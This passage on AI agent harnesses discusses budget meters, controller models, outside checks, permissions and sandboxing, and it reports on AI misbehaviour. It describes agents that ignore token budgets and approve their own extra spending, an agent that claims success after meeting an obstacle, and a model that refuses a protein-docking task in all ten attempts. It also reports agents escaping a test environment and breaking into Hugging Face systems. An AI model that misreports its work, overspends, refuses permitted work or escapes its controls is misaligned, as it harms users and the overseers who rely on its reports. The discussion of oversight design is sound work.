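Zeng and colleagues call their result an instance of the "bitter lesson", the idea that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but general methods eventually do better. In an ablation that supports this, putting Codex's prompt and tools into Freehand lowered GPT-6 Astra's scores by 2.5 to 3.8 points on two benchmarks and raised its costs by 53% to 68%. Taking away the model's control of its own history affected accuracy much less. So most of the gain came from the model's freedom to choose how to do the work, and these results add little to the case for letting models manage their own context.

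Some of the difference may not come from better judgement. With Codex's prompt and tools, the model refused a protein-docking task in all ten attempts, while in plain Freehand it completed the task every time. If that task belonged to the 70-task scientific benchmark, the refusals alone would lower the score by 1.4 points. A short prompt and a single tool can't be the whole explanation either, because PI is also very minimal and Claude Opus 5 did much worse in it than in OpenHands.

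### Whether models read the meter

Neither of Freehand's ablations isolates the effect of the meter, and another experiment suggests that a meter alone may do nothing. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, GPT-5.4 fixed bugs in public code with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a counter of the remaining tokens and a warning that exceeding the limit would fail the task.

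In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Spending and success rates barely changed, even when Ramp told the agents that using more tokens would lower their score. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more tokens, but the agents never used it in over 5,000 turns.

Ramp next forced the agent to decide whether to approve its own extra spending when it reached the limit. It approved the spending 97% of the time when the prompt presented approval as the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. The prompt's wording should not affect whether more work is worthwhile.

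Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in concluding that agents need outside control. GPT-5.4 is also older than the models that did well in Freehand. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will act on a number simply because it is shown one. VISTA's dashboard did change what models stored, perhaps because the size of each block was directly relevant to a choice they already had to make.

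Some harnesses combine a meter with reminders. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a version of openJiuwen for desktop work that counts the steps and shows the model its remaining budget before every call. When a counter reaches a threshold, the harness also reminds the agent to save. It never saves the work itself, because the same keyboard shortcut does different things in different programs. The hand-written rule therefore covers only when the agent should think about saving, and the model has to work out how to do it.

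How much a model spends on a task can also depend on what it is told about how its work will be used. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) gave Claude Code the same programming tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. In the first experiment, optimising a program cost 42–62% more when Claude Code was told that the code would become training data for a new model, with or without a warning that no human would review it. The additional work didn't improve the program, although extra care could be sensible if nobody will check the result. On a second task, repairing a planted fault, Claude Code took up to 19% more turns to find the same fix.

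### When another dollar is worth spending

Ramp also tried giving the decision to a separate model, called the controller. When the agent reaches its limit, it stops, and the controller receives the task, the tokens used, the files changed and the tests run, but not the agent's assessment of its own progress.

The controller earns 1 point for approving a run that would succeed, 0 for approving one that would fail, and half a point for refusing. If a run would succeed with probability p, approving it earns p points on average, so the controller should approve whenever p is above one half. Ramp tested six models on 100 stopped runs, 50 of which would have succeeded with more tokens.

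| Controller | Correct decisions | With a colleague's good advice | With a colleague's bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

Without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance. Ramp writes that the other four approved almost every run, but its accuracy figures imply that they approved only 53–59%, which looks more like guessing than optimism. When Ramp told the controllers each run's true probability of success, all six made the right decision every time. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't judge from the state of the work whether the agent was close to a solution. Most also trusted a colleague's advice far too much, so separating the controller from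 the agent doesn't protect the controller from bad information.

Outside this test, the value of a correct result varies. More work is worth paying for if the increase in the probability of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost. Suppose a repair is worth $20 and another attempt costs $1. An attempt that raises the chance of success from 30% to 40% is worth $2, so the agent should continue. If the chance would only rise from 90% to 92%, the attempt is worth 40 cents and the agent should stop. A meter can measure the cost and tests can help estimate the probabilities, but the user has to provide the $20 figure.

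### Who accepts the result

Many harnesses let the model alone decide when it has finished. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses for small models, including OpenCode and Goose, which accept that decision without checking the result. Mini-SWE-agent adds a step limit. Mingbird, a harness tuned for small models, also runs checks written in code.

An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes a familiar failure in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports success anyway. Kimi K3 did much the same in most of its failed openJiuwen runs.

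The harness can also hide evidence of mistakes from the agent. According to *FreeHand Agent Harness* (alokrm, 2026), DeepSeek Harness shortens tool outputs of more than 8,192 characters. If the only failed test is in the removed part, the agent may conclude that all the tests passed.

An outside check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent reports 100 jobs finished and 60 are correct. If the check catches 32 of the 40 incorrect results and rejects three correct ones, 65 jobs pass and 57 of them (88%) are correct. If the check makes many of the same mistakes as the agent, it might catch only ten incorrect results. With the same three correct results rejected, 87 jobs would pass and 57 of them (66%) would be correct.

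The checker also has to be good enough to judge the work. In the chemistry tests by Ye and colleagues, the weakest model's results got worse when it reviewed its own steps. Review with the evolved guidance also raised the average time per task from 100 to 237 seconds.

Most of these examples come from programming, where an agent can run tests. For a question about a long document, code can still do part of the checking. If an agent has to label 3,182 entries, a few lines can confirm that each entry has exactly one label, which would catch an agent that stopped halfway. This doesn't check whether the labels are right, but a fresh model call could relabel a random sample of 50. If 5% of the original labels were wrong, the sample would contain at least one error 92% of the time. The second call might make the same mistake, so agreement between the two would not prove that the labels are right.

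### Guidance and authority

Some of the text in a harness is guidance on how to do the work, and some states what other people allow the agent to do. "Put several questions in each sub-call" is guidance, and a better model may not need it. "Spend no more than $20" limits the use of the user's money, so even a model with perfect judgement about programming would have no right to exceed it.

Writing such a limit in a prompt does not enforce it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that guidance is text the model can see, while mandatory checks need controls outside the model's discretion. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, likewise argues that capabilities are moving into models but permissions, isolation and policy have to stay in the surrounding software. The article's example is a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their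 test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. These controls become more important as models improve, because better models are more capable of getting around a weak barrier.

Freehand removes both kinds of control. Its documentation warns that it has no isolated environment and doesn't ask for approval, so commands run with the user's full permissions. VibeTested repeats the advice to run untrusted code in a container or virtual machine, which would restore the outer limits without telling the model how to work.

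A harness can also use a model to enforce limits. In Codex, a language model reviews ambiguous actions before they run, according to a summary of the work by Barbaste and colleagues. This is still an outside check because the agent can't approve its own actions. But the reviewer can make mistakes, so Codex also uses the operating system to isolate the agent.

In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) propose a way to give agents more freedom within fixed limits. eBPF is a Linux technology that checks small programs before running them in the operating system's core. In their harness, ext, the agent writes its own rules, such as when to compact its history. Before the harness loads these rules, a verifier proves that they stay within the limits.

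Their example is a fixed rule in Claude Code, which ends a session if the context window fills up again immediately after compaction three times in a row. The rule stops an agent that is making no progress, but it can also stop one that needs to read a lot. Wang and Akella had Opus 5.5 build a social-network server with a 100,000-token context budget, and report that the timing of compaction determined whether the model finished. They ran each set-up only once, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how much ext helps.

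### What the limits cost

Restrictions that protect other people can still make an agent less useful. Freestyle's *youre starving your agent*, a company blog post, compares a restricted agent to an intern who can't deploy code, spend money or make design decisions. The intern can do little damage but isn't much help. Freestyle argues that better engineering can't remove this trade-off. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* makes a similar point about isolation, which limits the harm an agent can do but may cut it off from something it needs.

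Asking for approval also slows an agent down. If it asks permission 12 times during a job and a person takes five minutes to answer each time, the job takes an extra hour. Waiting may be reasonable before a payment or a change to a live website, but not before every file edit.

Freestyle recommends starting by deciding which restrictions are necessary, instead of giving the agent only the abilities it is expected to need. The same approach would let the 35-second build finish. The limit of 20 seconds per command may be a crude way to keep a run from using too much computing time. The owner could instead allow 30 minutes for the whole job, enforce that total in code, and let the model decide how to divide it among commands.
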